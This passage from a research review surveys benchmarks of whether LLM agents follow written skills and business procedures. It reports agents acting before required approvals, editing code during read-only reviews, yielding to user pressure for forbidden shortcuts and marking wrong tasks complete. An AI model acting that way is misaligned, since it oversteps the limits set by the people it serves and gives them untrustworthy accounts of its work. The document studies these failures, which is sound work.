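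Preloading raised the use of the skill, especially for models that had seldom opened it. Use rose most for skills with obscure names, such as `moltbook-validator` and `tdd`, because it is hard to tell from the names when to use them. But in pairs where the agent had used the skill both times, the scores were nearly the same.

Preloading therefore helps when an agent would otherwise not read a procedure, but it does little to prevent skipped steps. Han and colleagues describe GPT-5.5 and MiniMax M3 in Codex as "read-and-skip" because both nearly always used the skill but met only about half of its requirements.

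### Conditions, order and exceptions

The steps of a procedure depend on each other. One step may be valid only after another, or a general permission may have an exception further down. *SLBench* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used skills from a public library to test whether agents respect eight such relations. The table gives the range of failure rates across six models, three in Codex and three in Claude Code.

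| Relation | Example of a failure | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| Precondition: something must hold before the action | The agent sends an email before anyone approves it | 38–86% |
| Postcondition: the task isn't complete without a follow-up | It processes patient notes but leaves the files on disk | 36–57% |
| Constraint: the action is allowed only within a limit | It writes raw database commands where the skill rules them out | 9–80% |
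| Conjunction: several obligations apply together | It updates one of two databases | 0–50% |
| Fallback: a second route applies if the first fails | It carries on with a failed software release instead of undoing it | 0–18% |
| Exception: a special case defeats the general rule | It uses the emergency route when there is no emergency | 33–57% |
| Override: a stronger rule takes priority | It lets a change through despite a critical blocker | 25–100% |
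| Conflict: the agent can't satisfy both instructions | It edits the code during a read-only review | 50–67% |

Preconditions are the most worrying category, because a large share of the cases test them and every model failed often, frequently by acting before the required approval or check. Agents had the least trouble with fallbacks, perhaps because a failed action is hard to overlook. The rates for overrides are much less certain, because they could come from as few as four cases.

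Overall, the share of unsafe results ranged from 35.1% for Claude Opus 4.7 to 70.2% for GPT-5.5, with the other models between 39.5% and 57.0%. Those two models may have been tested on fewer cases than the others. The benchmark has 86 cases, but their percentages match 20 and 40 unsafe results out of 57, and no whole number of results out of 86 gives either percentage. Claude Opus 4.7's rate is also low partly because the grader couldn't classify 35.1% of its runs.

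Chen and colleagues picked relations whose violation would do serious harm and wrote requests that mildly pressed the agent to take a shortcut, such as asking it to "unblock this", so these figures don't estimate how often agents break rules in ordinary use. An agent that gives in to such a request may be putting the user's wishes ahead of the procedure, which is a different failure from reversion.

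The unsafe rate also depends on the grading rule, which counts a run as unsafe if it contains any sign of a violation, even alongside signs of correct behaviour. The researchers checked 16 cases and found both in six. Prioritising the signs of correct behaviour would have halved the unsafe rate across the 16, from 37.5% to 18.8%. The stricter rule is reasonable because the violations were usually actions, such as running a forbidden command, while the safe signs were often just a mention of the right requirement.

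Unclear writing is another possible explanation, so Chen and colleagues had three people read 12 of the cases that agents had got wrong. The readers found none of them ambiguous and agreed on the safe action every time. The researchers then rewrote the skills to make the conditions and priorities more prominent, without changing the rules. Violations by GPT-5.5 in Codex fell from 11 of the 12 cases to five.

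So text that is clear to a careful person can still be easy for an agent to miss. If the model had been acting purely out of habit, more prominent wording shouldn't have helped so much. The five remaining violations are harder to attribute to the wording. In one, the agent edited the live release settings before testing the change in a trial environment, although the skill required testing first.

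### Following the text too literally

Agents sometimes fail because they rely on the procedure too much. *Demystifying Agent Skills* (2026) labels 10.0% of cases with a skill "misapplied or ignored", compared with 0.8% of cases in raw execution. The label covers both this kind of failure and cases where the agent fell back on its own knowledge. In many of the labelled cases, the guidance was plausible, but the agent applied it mechanically, overlooked a condition or kept an assumption that no longer held.

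Agents can also open a procedure that doesn't apply. Han and colleagues wrote 53 tasks that were on the same topic as a skill but didn't need its steps. The six models they tested disagreed on nine of these tasks, and on those nine, Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 each opened the skill seven times. Both models are also among the best at opening a skill when it is relevant, which may partly reflect a general readiness to open anything that looks related.

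### Does a departure change the result?

Han and colleagues tested whether an agent that skips half of a procedure still does better than one with no procedure. They compared each of 779 Claude Code runs in which the agent had opened the skill with a run of the same model on the same task without any skills. They grouped the pairs by the combined score of the run with the skill.

The skill improved task completion only when that score was above about 0.5. Below that level, agents did worse than with no skill. Han and colleagues think these agents commit to the prescribed tools or format but don't carry the method through, so the result meets neither the skill's requirements nor the agent's usual standard.

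All eight models averaged between 0.54 and 0.66 in Claude Code after opening the skill, so the typical run was only slightly above the break-even point. The pattern doesn't prove that better compliance would have helped the weak runs, because an agent that gets stuck early will miss many of the prescribed steps and fail the task however good the skill is. Comparing paired runs on the same task controls for the task's difficulty, but not for a run that goes badly for some other reason.

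## How well do agents follow company procedures?

A company that writes a procedure for refunds, account checks, content moderation or shipping usually expects its agent to follow it, even when a shortcut would give the same result. Agents' scores on tests of such procedures vary widely. GPT-4 took the correct path in 99.8% of runs on one test, but the researchers had rewritten the procedures until the agent could follow them. On a harder set from Amazon, the best agent averaged 72%. The errors that researchers have traced are mostly skipped checks, misjudged conditions and poor choices of tool. None of these tests was designed to detect when a model falls back on its own knowledge, so they provide little evidence of how often that happens.

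### Why a right result isn't enough

As with the phone company's identity check, an agent can break a binding procedure and still get the right result, sometimes only by luck. If a bank's agent makes a transfer without the required balance check, the result is correct when the customer has enough money, but the same behaviour would overdraw the account of a customer who doesn't.

If an agent skips a required balance check, a test that scores only results will miss the error unless it includes a customer with too little money. A test that scores the agent's steps will catch it on the first run. Some required steps, such as reading a legal notice to a customer, may not affect the result. However, strict scoring of steps can also fail an agent for harmless variations, such as making two unrelated checks in the opposite order, so the test's author has to decide which differences matter.

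### Fifty customer-service procedures

Ye and colleagues built the Grounded Customer Service Benchmark to test agents on company procedures. It covers five industries with ten use cases each, such as cancelling a food order or making an appointment with a banker. GPT generated the use cases and drafted the procedures, which the researchers then corrected by hand. Two agents, both running GPT-4, attempted every use case 100 times, for 5,000 runs per agent.

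A simulator replaces the company's systems and returns a random result whenever the agent calls a function. The probability of each result is proportional to the number of endings it leads to, so the test also covers the more complicated branches. If "yes" leads to three endings and "no" leads to one, the simulator returns "yes" three-quarters of the time.

Path accuracy covers the whole route, while leaf accuracy covers only the last call on each correct path. In the phone company's procedure, the correct path for a customer with an outage is to confirm the customer's identity, check the account's status, check for outages and look up the repair time. Only the repair-time lookup counts towards leaf accuracy. As defined, leaf accuracy also ignores extra calls, so an agent could look up the repair time, needlessly escalate the case to technical support and still pass.

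SOP-Agent received one step of the procedure at a time, with only the functions for that step. A standard ReAct agent received the whole procedure as bullet points in its prompt, with no worked examples.

| Industry | ReAct, path | ReAct, leaf | SOP-Agent, path and leaf |
|---|---|---|---|
| Online retail | 77.1% | 82.5% | 100% |
| Food delivery | 72.5% | 88.8% | 99.9% |
| Ride-hailing | 75.9% | 84.1% | 99.8% |
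| Telecommunications | 56.8% | 76.6% | 99.7% |
| Banking | 49.8% | 56.5% | 99.7% |
| Average | 66.4% | 77.7% | 99.8% |

Ye and colleagues give the ReAct agent's average path accuracy as 67.4%, but their five figures average 66.4%.

The gap between the two ReAct scores is the share of runs that ended correctly even though the agent missed a required call or made a wrong one. It was largest in telecommunications, at almost 20 points, or about a quarter of the runs there that ended correctly. In banking the gap was much smaller, because when the agent departed from the procedure, it usually got the ending wrong too.

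### What the 99.8% is worth

Ye and colleagues warn against using these results to judge which system is better, because the way they made the data "inherently introduces biases" into comparisons. They say they included the ReAct agent only to look for gaps in existing systems.

The main bias comes from how the researchers corrected the procedures. They ran SOP-Agent on each one about 20 times with random results. If any run went wrong, a person rewrote the procedure, and they repeated this until every run succeeded. The rewording of the telephone company's conditions, described earlier, was one such correction. Nobody rewrote the procedures to suit the ReAct agent.

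This selection doesn't fully explain the near-perfect score. A procedure that SOP-Agent followed only 95% of the time would still have had about a one-in-three chance of passing 20 runs in a row (0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.36), but the final failure rate was far below 5%, at nine runs in 5,000. The tasks were also easy to carry out. Besides taking no arguments, the functions returned only a simple label, a number, or a yes or no, and none of the procedures contained loops.

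SOP-Agent appears to have failed only in the nine runs described earlier, six in which the model took a wrong branch and three in which it invented a function. Ye and colleagues classed none of these failures as reversion, and SOP-Agent's filter gives the model little opportunity to revert.

The ReAct agent had no such filter, so it was freer to fall back on its own knowledge, and it took a wrong path in nearly 1,700 runs. Those runs would be a much better place to look for this behaviour, but Ye and colleagues don't analyse them.

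### Thirteen procedures from industry

*SOP-Bench* (Nandi, Datta and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on longer and messier procedures from 12 business domains, including finance, healthcare, logistics and content moderation. It has 2,411 tasks and 13 procedures, one for each domain plus a second version of the procedure for detecting abuse of a referral scheme.

In the warehouse procedure, for example, the agent first compares a package's barcode with the expected product. If they don't match, it labels the package "Wrong Item" and skips the remaining checks. Otherwise, it checks the quantity and destination, looks for damage in a picture of the package, and then calculates any penalty.

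Industry experts drafted the procedures in *SOP-Bench* (Nandi, Datta and colleagues, 2025). Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet v2 then refined the text and generated the tools and data, and experts checked the results. The model's instructions, which appear in an earlier version of the paper, call for "advanced industry jargon" and ways to increase complexity, so the procedures may be harder to read than many real ones.

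Real procedures can also be confusing because they leave out details. Nandi and colleagues cite a patient registration procedure from a Texas university health centre that tells staff to verify a patient's insurance in two separate steps, without explaining how to do it or why they should do it twice. Experienced staff can fill in these details from their knowledge of the job, but an agent has to guess.

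The benchmark defines three measures. If an agent attempts *n* tasks, marks *n*_c of them complete and gets *n*_a right, then

- execution completion rate = *n*_c / *n*;
- conditional task success rate = *n*_a / *n*_c;
- task success rate = *n*_a / *n*.

The last is the product of the first two. All three depend on the agent's final output, not on the steps it took, but that output often includes intermediate findings. For patient registration, the agent must report the results of the insurance, prescription and pharmacy checks, along with two risk levels and the final decision. Skipping a check will often lead to a wrong entry, but an agent that guesses every entry correctly will pass.

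### Results by procedure and agent

Nandi and colleagues built two agents and put the full procedure in the prompt of each. The function-calling agent uses the model's built-in format for tool calls and is allowed up to 10 rounds. The ReAct agent writes out its reasoning between calls and is allowed up to 15. The table gives success rates for Claude 4 Opus, which had the highest average with both agents, and the best rate any of the 11 models achieved with either agent.

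| Procedure | Tokens | Tools | Claude 4 Opus, function calling | Claude 4 Opus, ReAct | Best of all models |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patient registration | 753 | 6 | 92% | 100% | 100% |
| Email sorting | 766 | 4 | 98% | 98% | 99% |
| Referral abuse, easy | 1,502 | 3 | 95% | 97% | 98% |
| Aircraft inspection | 834 | 7 | 45% | 97% | 99% |
| Referral abuse, hard | 2,576 | 6 | 98% | 96% | 98% |
| Video moderation | 1,249 | 25 | 79% | 94% | 95% |
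| Dangerous goods | 775 | 5 | 73% | 83% | 87% |
| Warehouse inspection | 653 | 12 | 56% | 65% | 69% |
| Fake web traffic | 854 | 6 | 79% | 60% | 86% |
| Customer service | 1,457 | 10 | 56% | 56% | 79% |
| Video annotation | 4,492 | 26 | 37% | 38% | 58% |
| Business checks | 1,359 | 8 | 43% | 31% | 58% |
| Content flagging | 850 | 4 | 36% | 27% | 60% |
| Average | 1,394 | 9 | 68.2% | 72.4% | |

The ReAct agent's lead comes almost entirely from aircraft inspection. On the other 12 procedures, both agents average 70%. Something seems to have gone wrong with the function-calling agent on aircraft inspection, because none of the eight Claude models scored above 54% with it, while most scored above 85% with ReAct.

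Claude 4 Opus marked at least 99% of tasks complete on every procedure, including the ones it usually got wrong. With ReAct, for example, it completed 99% of the content-flagging tasks but got only 27% right. A company therefore can't rely on the agent to stop or ask for help when it has misapplied the procedure.

Nandi and colleagues also point out that newer models didn't always do better. With ReAct, Claude 4 Opus averaged 72.4% and the later Claude 4.5 Sonnet 63.3%. With function calling, the two were almost level, at 68.2% and 67.5%. On the procedure for detecting fake web traffic, Claude 4.5 Sonnet scored 86% with function calling and 37% with ReAct. Since the model and procedure were the same, most of its ReAct failures there had to do with the agent's design. The ReAct agent has to write its tool calls in a set text format, which may suit newer models less well than the built-in format,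 but Nandi and colleagues didn't test this.

Even the best of these models are much weaker than the strongest models of late 2026, so their scores don't show what current agents can do.

### Text, tools or habit?

We have to infer the causes of the failures from comparisons, because SOP-Bench doesn't sort them into types. The clearest evidence is about tool choice. The video-annotation procedure comes with 26 tools, but the agent needs only six. When Nandi and colleagues removed the other 20, Claude 4.5 Sonnet's success rate with ReAct rose from 20.8% to 37%. The extra tools therefore caused some of the failures, but the agent still failed on most tasks without them.

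Branching seems to be a problem for some agents but not others. The hard version of the referral procedure has 12 decision points and seven possible outcomes, compared with three in the easy version. It also has more tools and more information to weigh. Claude 4 Opus did equally well on both, though it took longer on the hard one. But Nandi and colleagues report that Llama 3.3 70B fell from 52.5% on the easy version to 8.5% on the hard one, and DeepSeek-R1 fell from 52.5% to 6%. Claude 3.7 Sonnet fell from 69.5% to 10% with ReAct but scored about 96% on both versions with function calling, so it could evidently handle the extra branches.

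The researchers suggest that long text may be a bigger obstacle than branching, because agents did badly on the longest procedure, for video annotation. They call the evidence inconclusive, since the procedures also differ in subject and number of tools. Across the 13 procedures, the correlation between length and Claude 4 Opus's ReAct score is only about −0.3, and it becomes slightly positive when video annotation is excluded. The experts' difficulty ratings correlate somewhat more strongly with the scores, at about −0.5, but 13 procedures are too few to be sure of either figure.

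Some apparent failures may be disagreements about what the procedure means. Nandi and colleagues deliberately made some conditions in the content-flagging and customer-service procedures ambiguous, and no model scored above 60% on content flagging. Claude 3.5 Sonnet v2 scored 60% and 57% with the two agents, while no other Claude model exceeded 39%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet v2 generated the data behind the correct answers, so it may have interpreted the rules the way those answers assume. This explanation is uncertain because DeepSeek-R1 also reached 60% and experts had checked the data.

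None of these comparisons isolates reversion, because Nandi and colleagues always supplied the procedure and so had no runs without it for comparison.

*SOP-Maze* (Wang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) also tests models on complicated business procedures. According to Nandi and colleagues, the benchmark covers ambiguity and dependencies between steps but has no tools. It can therefore test how well a model interprets a procedure, but not whether an agent makes the required tool calls.

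### Checking conditions before acting

SOPBench, without the hyphen, is a different benchmark. Its first version appeared in March 2025 as *AgentOrca* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2025), with 663 tasks in banking, healthcare, a library, an online market and a department of motor vehicles. The later version, *SOPBench* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2025), has seven customer-service domains and 167 tools.

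Each task starts with a request for a service, such as booking a driving test. Before booking it, the agent must verify that the customer is old enough, is eligible for the test and has asked for a valid time slot. A procedure can require one condition, several together, any one of several, or several in a fixed order. A check may have conditions of its own, such as logging the customer in first.

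The researchers generate the tasks by varying which conditions hold. The agent should book the test if all three hold, but refuse if the customer is eligible and the slot is invalid. GPT-4o then writes a customer request and a database that match the chosen conditions.

An ordinary program contains the same rules as code and works out the correct result. The agent has only the written rules. It passes a task if it meets three requirements:

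1. It never performs a service whose conditions don't hold.
2. The database ends up in the same state as in the program's version.
3. It makes every required check before the action that depends on it.

The third requirement detects guessing. An agent that books a test for an eligible customer without checking the customer's age meets the first two requirements but fails the third.

In the first version, GPT-4o passed 69% of the tasks and Claude 3.5 Sonnet passed 49%. Among the open models, Qwen2.5-72B passed about 32% and Llama 3.1 70B about 31%. Scores also varied by domain. Claude 3.5 Sonnet passed 72% of the banking tasks but only 33% of the library tasks. OpenAI's o1, which reasons at length before answering, was tested only on the healthcare tasks and passed 92% of them, compared with 74% for GPT-4o.

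### Skipped checks and the search for a motive

The most common errors in this first version were missing or misordered checks, followed by wrong decisions about whether the service was allowed. Mistakes in tool calls were rare. SOP-Agent's nine failures might suggest almost the opposite, because its filter makes it hard to skip a step.

Agents might skip checks because they have a habit of granting requests promptly, or because they can't find the relevant rule in a prompt that contains the rules for every service in the domain. Li and colleagues tested the second explanation by giving agents only the requested service, its checks and the rules for them. Every model except GPT-4o did considerably better, so finding the right rules was part of the problem. Most models also did worse as the number of conditions increased.

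A direct test of whether an agent falls back on its own knowledge would give it a rule that contradicts that knowledge. The benchmark's minimum age for a driving test is 16, which is typical in the United States, so a model might apply it without using the procedure. If the procedure set the minimum at 14 and the agent still turned away a 15-year-old, that would be much better evidence that it was relying on its own knowledge.

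Pressure from customers also led agents to break the rules. In the standard test, the customer makes one request and then says nothing more. Li and colleagues added a test in which GPT-4o played a customer who kept trying to persuade the agent to carry out a forbidden request. On healthcare tasks, the pass rate fell from 82% to 53% with GPT-4o as the agent, and from 51% to 26% with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The rates without pressure don't match those for the full set of 130 healthcare tasks, but they are consistent with a subset of 82 tasks. As with the requests for shortcuts in SLBench, the agents were probably deferring to the user rather than falling back on their own knowledge.

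### Newer scores, and the problem of refusals

*Compile, Then Page* (Yu, Yin and colleagues, 2026) re-examined the banking tasks in SOPBench and left out nine of the 134 because earlier agents had never passed them. The nine tasks came from three services, and the researchers confirmed simulator faults that kept agents from succeeding in two of them. A score on the full set therefore understates what agents can do.

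On the remaining 125 tasks, three of the benchmark's official configurations tied for the best score, 82.4%, but they made different mistakes. In 86 of the tasks the agent should refuse the request, and in 39 it should carry it out. From the published rates we can work out the following:

| Model | Correct refusals | Services correctly carried out | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini-high | 78 of 86 (91%) | 25 of 39 (64%) | 103 of 125 |
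| GPT-4o | 73 of 86 (85%) | 30 of 39 (77%) | 103 of 125 |

A bank might well prefer o4-mini-high, because wrongly approving a loan or transfer usually costs more than wrongly refusing one. The total does not reflect this difference.

Moderate scores are also hard to interpret because so many of the requests should be refused. If the grader accepts a refusal even when the agent skipped the required checks, an agent that refused every request would score 69%.

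Yu and colleagues also ran six models in their own harness, with the rules in the benchmark's official wording. Qwen3.7-Plus scored 85.6%, two versions of Qwen3.6 scored 81.6% and 79.2%, and DeepSeek-V4-Flash scored 70.4%. The older Qwen2.5-7B and GPT-4o-mini scored 65.6% and 60.8%. Qwen2.5-7B scores only 5.2% on the official leaderboard, which uses the full set of tasks and a different harness, so its score evidently depends heavily on the setup.

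Many of DeepSeek-V4-Flash's errors can be traced to the procedures' official wording, which doesn't clearly separate what must be true from how the agent should verify it and leaves out some information about the order of checks. When Yu and colleagues replaced it with pseudocode that gives a method for each check, the model's score rose from 70.4% to 86.4%. It passed 26 tasks it had failed with the official wording and failed six it had passed. Qwen3.7-Plus scored 85.6% with either text, gaining nine tasks and losing nine, so unclear wording can't explain most of its remaining errors.

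## Why does a model fall back on its own knowledge?

Ye and colleagues blamed GPT-4's internal knowledge for its mistake of picking up the desk lamp, but that mistake could have at least five causes. Tests with altered maths problems and puzzles show that models sometimes ignore clear text and give a familiar solution. Yet recent models almost always followed household rules that researchers had reversed. Agents also break rules for reasons unrelated to habit, such as losing track of the situation.

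### Five explanations

| Explanation | When the failures should occur | What we would see in the lamp task |
|---|---|---|
| A habit from training outweighs the text | On steps that oppose what the model does unprompted, even if the text is clear and recent | The agent takes the lamp even when the clock is next to it |
| The step is lost in a long context | More often as the record grows, and less often if the step is repeated just before the decision | The agent takes the right object early on but the lamp after a long search |
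| The wording is ambiguous | Where human readers also disagree, and less often after rewording | The agent takes "the object" to mean the lamp |
| The model misjudges which step it is on | When the situation is hard to track, whether or not the step is unusual | The agent thinks it already has the clock |
| The model decides the step is unnecessary | Where the step adds nothing, and rarely where it matters | The agent plans to carry the lamp to the clock instead |

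An agent that ignores a written rule may be following another instruction rather than a habit from training. *One Skill Takes Over* (2026) tested a coding agent with two skill files in its context, both about how to describe a code change. The model followed all six rules of one skill and ignored the other, except for a rule that both shared. It ignored even the rules that didn't conflict with any others, and the order of the files made no difference. When the researchers merged the two files into one, the same model followed the rules of both.

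### Familiar problems with a changed condition

The most direct evidence of habit comes from reasoning problems. In *Reasoning Model is Stubborn*, Jang, Kim and colleagues (2025) altered well-known problems so that the usual solution gives the wrong answer. Their test has 84 maths problems, 34 from AIME, a US school competition, and 50 from the hardest level of MATH500, a standard test set. It also has 80 puzzles, which are variations on ten classic ones.

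GPT-4o-mini wrote the maths problems, five variants of each original. OpenAI's o4-mini then removed variants that were contradictory, unsolvable or too similar to the original, and a person checked the rest.

One of the puzzles is about breeding rabbits. In the classic version, each mature pair produces a new pair every month, so the number of pairs follows the Fibonacci sequence (1, 1, 2, 3, 5, 8). In the altered version, the first pair is permanently infertile, so the number never changes. A model answering without extended reasoning got this right. A reasoning model, which writes out a long chain of thought before answering, dismissed the literal reading as trivial, treated the rabbits as temporarily infertile, and gave the Fibonacci answer.

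To separate habit from misreading, Jang and colleagues counted only the runs in which the model had taken in the changed condition:

p-pass@1 = (correct runs that took in the condition) / (all runs that took in the condition).

GPT-4o-mini compared the first 15 paragraphs of each run's output with the problem and the reference solution to judge whether the model had recognized the condition. The table gives this score in percent, first for the ordinary model or mode and then for the reasoning one.

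| Models | AIME | MATH500 | Puzzles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B → QwQ-32B | 59 → 49 | 56 → 48 | 41 → 39 |
| Qwen3-32B, thinking off → on | 45 → 33 | 51 → 35 | 74 → 38 |
| Qwen3-235B, thinking off → on | 46 → 24 | 55 → 27 | 74 → 38 |
| DeepSeek V3 → R1 | 55 → 49 | 61 → 49 | 66 → 52 |
| ChatGPT-4o → o3-mini | 38 → 37 | 43 → 50 | 64 → 59 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, thinking off → on | 59 → 50 | 57 → 56 | 70 → 69 |
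| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, thinking off → on | 58 → 57 | 42 → 40 | 80 → 66 |

The reasoning version did worse in 20 of the 21 comparisons, though many of the gaps are small. The two Qwen3 models had the largest drops. With thinking on, Qwen3-32B noticed the changed condition in 96% of puzzle runs, up from 84% with it off, but answered correctly in only 38% of those runs because it often disregarded the condition later in its reasoning.

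Jang and colleagues found three patterns in the models' reasoning. In *interpretation overload*, the model keeps producing new readings of a plain condition and switches between them, as in the rabbit example. In *input distrust*, it treats part of the question as a typo or a translation error. One model treated "this is not a Tower of Hanoi problem" as a typo and solved the Tower of Hanoi. In *partial instruction attention*, the model follows only some of the instructions, usually the last or most prominent. This third pattern could just as well be a case of lost text.

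Telling Qwen3-32B that the question contained no typos and that it must follow the instructions raised its scores by 3 to 12 points, depending on the hint. Its best scores with these hints were 45% on the altered AIME problems and 47% on the altered MATH500 problems, far below the 75% and 88% it scored on the originals.

The maths scores are less reliable than the puzzle scores, because three of the six maths problems printed as samples are faulty. One asks for every *x* that satisfies (x² + 2x + 1)/(x² − 1) = 2 and gives the answers as 3 and −1. But −1 makes the denominator zero, so a model that correctly answered 3 would be marked wrong. Another asks for the smallest positive value of (*abc* − *def*)/(*ghi*), where the letters are the numbers from 1 to 9 in some order and the first six letters use six consecutive numbers. The reference answer is 1/36, but (1 × 5 × 6 − 2 × 3 × 4)/(7 × 8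 × 9) gives a smaller value, 1/84. A third asks for the least value of *a* + *b*, where the only limit on *b* is that it must be greater than 1. The sum has no least value, since *b* can always be a little closer to 1, so there is good reason to distrust the question.

In these problems, the model has no tools, receives no observations and has no procedure to follow, so the results show that a habit can override clear text, but they don't measure how often this happens in agents.

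### Do reasoning and larger models revert more?

Longer reasoning gives a model more opportunity to return to a familiar solution. In the wrong answers that Jang and colleagues examined, later parts of the reasoning resembled the original problem's solution more than earlier parts did. Cutting off Qwen3-32B's reasoning after 2,000 tokens raised its score on the altered AIME problems from 33% to 54%, but it lowered the score on the original problems from 75% to 31%, so it is not a good fix. More reasoning helped o4-mini, whose score on altered MATH500 problems rose from 39% at low effort to 53% at high effort.

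*Inverse IFEval* (2025) found that reasoning usually helps with a different kind of conflict, in which instructions oppose conventions that models learn in training. Its 1,012 instructions include requests for code without comments and for deliberately wrong answers. On the English half, the thinking version of Qwen3-235B scored 54% and the non-thinking version 40%. OpenAI's o3 scored highest, at 76%. Larger models also tended to do better.

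The thinking version of Qwen3-235B succeeded more often than the other version when asked for deliberately wrong answers (58% against 22%), but slightly less often when asked for code without comments (80% against 85%).

The two tests may give different results because they present the conflict differently. "Leave out comments" is plainly an order, and a model that thinks first can check its draft against that order. A changed premise in a famous puzzle looks more like a mistake, and a model that thinks longer has more time to "correct" it. Written procedures can contain both kinds of conflict. "Take the clock, not the lamp" is an order, while a step that reverses standard practice could look like the author's error.

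### When a document contradicts the model

Researchers have studied conflicts over facts much more than conflicts over actions. Jeripity Venkata (2026), in *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict*, asked five models 450 questions on topics such as who directed a film. A sentence with a false answer preceded each question. Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave the false answer 99.1% of the time and GPT-5.5 did so 98.4% of the time. When the models answered from memory before being given the same sentence, the rates fell to 85.1% and 84.0%.

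After a model had committed to an answer, it was less likely to accept a false answer from the text if the subject was well known. Llama 4 Maverick accepted the false answer for 85% of the most obscure subjects but only 54% of the best known. Across the five models, each 2.7-fold increase in a subject's Wikipedia page views lowered the odds of following the text by 31% to 40%.

The task's wording mattered even more. Models followed the text nearly every time when told to use only the document, but only 6% to 71% of the time when told to use their own knowledge. Models are also more likely to accept a passage that is plausibly written. In two older studies that Jeripity Venkata compares, models kept their own answer about 47% of the time when researchers had only swapped a name in a passage. They accepted the new answer about 96% of the time when the passage was written fluently around it.

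A model can resist new information because of its own previous answer, even when it has no relevant knowledge from training. *DERELAB* (Sadhu, Shahad and Marino, 2026) tested nine models on reasoning about invented words, such as "Kitylu", about which they had no prior knowledge. Nearly all of them accepted new evidence more readily when it agreed with their previous answer than when it opposed it. Several correctly identified that an update weakened a conclusion but still kept the conclusion. An agent's own earlier words may have the same effect as an earlier answer. In a ReAct agent, a thought such as "I need the lamp" stays in the context and could make the agent less likely to follow the next line of the procedure.

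In *Task Matters* (2025), text that contradicted the models' knowledge lowered their scores on every type of task except those that required no knowledge. A step that only requires copying a value may therefore be less affected by such a contradiction than one that requires a judgement about the subject.

### Inside the network

Some researchers have studied models' internal activity to find what determines whether a model uses the text or its own knowledge. Earlier work that Jeripity Venkata summarises found that some attention heads (the parts of a network that move information between words) mainly bring in facts from the context, while others mainly bring in remembered facts. Feed-forward layers, another part of the network, can overwrite information taken from the text.

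Lou, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Which Knowledge Should LLMs Trust?*, found that they could shift the balance with a single adjustment. They gave four models of 7 to 9 billion parameters a question on its own, such as what the capital of France is, and then the same question after a sentence naming Lyon. At one layer, they recorded the model's internal state as a long list of numbers and calculated the average difference:

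v = mean(h_question alone) − mean(h_question with false text).

Adding α*v* to the model's state *h* while it answered a new question pushed it towards its own knowledge when α was positive and towards the text when α was negative. On one set of factual conflicts, Gemma-2-9B gave the remembered answer 33% of the time without the adjustment and 81% with a positive α. With a negative α, it followed the text 65% of the time, up from 53%.

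The same adjustment, calculated from factual conflicts, improved rule following much less. Pushing the models towards the text raised their scores by 5 to 20 points on a test with deliberately false documents, but by only 1 to 4 points on IFEval, which tests whether models follow instructions about format and content. We might expect a larger gain on IFEval if a general preference for internal knowledge caused most broken instructions. However, models may store habits of action differently from facts, and Lou and colleagues don't claim that their adjustment captures the whole mechanism.

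### Lost text, unclear text and misjudged steps

Many failures to use a text have nothing to do with the model's prior knowledge. *CL-bench* (Dou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gave ten models long documents containing new knowledge, such as the laws of a fictional country or the manual for an invented drone system. Some documents were altered versions of real material, so they could conflict with what the models had learned in training. The best model, GPT-5.1, solved 23.7% of the 1,899 tasks. To solve a task, an answer had to meet every criterion, and tasks had about 17 criteria on average. A model with an independent 92% chance of meeting each criterion would solve about 24% of tasks.

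Of GPT-5.1's failed answers, 55% ignored something in the document and 62% misused something in it, and many did both. Stronger models tended to ignore less but misused the text about as often as weaker ones. Every model for which Dou and colleagues plotted results by length solved fewer tasks as the input grew, as the lost-text explanation predicts, but longer documents may also come with harder tasks.

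Ambiguity can explain only a small part of this. *Agentic Context Learning with Self-Discovered Specification* (2026) traced 95.5% of the requirements in these tasks to the supplied text, which stated 71.6% outright.

Ambiguous instructions better explain some errors by household robots. In *From Language to Action* (2026), many models told to put all the objects away on a shelf tried to shelve a large television, then correctly moved the intended mug, box and cube. They followed the text too literally, and relying more on common knowledge would have helped.

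An agent can also see useful text and not use it. In *Agents Explore but Agents Ignore*, Engländer, Althammer and colleagues (2026) hid complete solutions in agents' working environments. In over 90% of attempts at AppWorld, a set of tasks on simulated apps, agents saw documentation for a command that returns the full solution, but they used the command in fewer than 7%. The agents may have treated the command as cheating, which would be a good reason not to use it.

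The best evidence that models misjudge whether a step applies comes from a small file-management task. In *Computation, Not Memory*, Mouseli and Moayedi (2026) told agents never to move a locked file. Messages announced when a file's lock changed but not whether the file was now locked, so the agent had to work this out from the history. Without reasoning, Qwen3-8B broke the rule in 22.8% of its attempts to move or delete a file. When it reasoned before each command, the rate fell to about 2%. Because the rule was the same in both cases, the improvement came from working out whether it applied.

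Old notes could make the agent more likely to break a rule. In 75 cases, the agent had correctly noted that a file was unlocked, but a later message meant that it was now locked. Without fresh reasoning, Qwen3-8B moved the file in 31 cases if its notes were still in the context and in 10 if they were not. With both notes and fresh reasoning, it still moved the file in 21 cases. The outdated information came from the agent's own notes, not from training, but an observer could easily mistake these errors for reversion because the agent acted on that information against a clear rule.

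A detailed procedure can help an agent track which steps it has completed. *SurgeCount* (2026) tested a two-armed robot that counts surgical sponges. The model directing the robot misjudged whether a subtask was complete 1.7% of the time with the full written protocol and 10.6% of the time with a minimal prompt.

### Household rules in reverse

*LUDIUS* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to testing whether agents fall back on their own knowledge. It reversed the rules that a household robot had to follow while helping a simulated family celebrate the Korean New Year. One of the original rules was to serve elders before children, and the reversed rule put children first. A model that passed the original version by relying on its knowledge of the custom should have failed the reversed one.

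Seven models each attempted 11 episodes, giving 77 model-episode pairs. Kim and colleagues examined the 57 pairs in which the model had passed with the original rule. In 56 of them, the model also passed with the reversed rule. In one episode, for example, GPT-5.6 Sol used both hands to give an elder an object under the original rule and only one hand under the reversed rule. The only failure came from Gemini 4 Argon, which used up its allowance of calls by repeatedly searching its memory, so there was no clear case of a model falling back on its own knowledge.

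The 57 pairs aren't independent, because the same 11 episodes recur across models. If they were, a true reversion rate of 5% would produce no cases only about one time in 20 (0.95⁵⁷ ≈ 0.05). The rules are also short and explicit, and models may not have a strong default for how many hands to use. GPT-4o, the model closest to the one Ye and colleagues used, passed only one of the original episodes, so the result is almost entirely about newer models.

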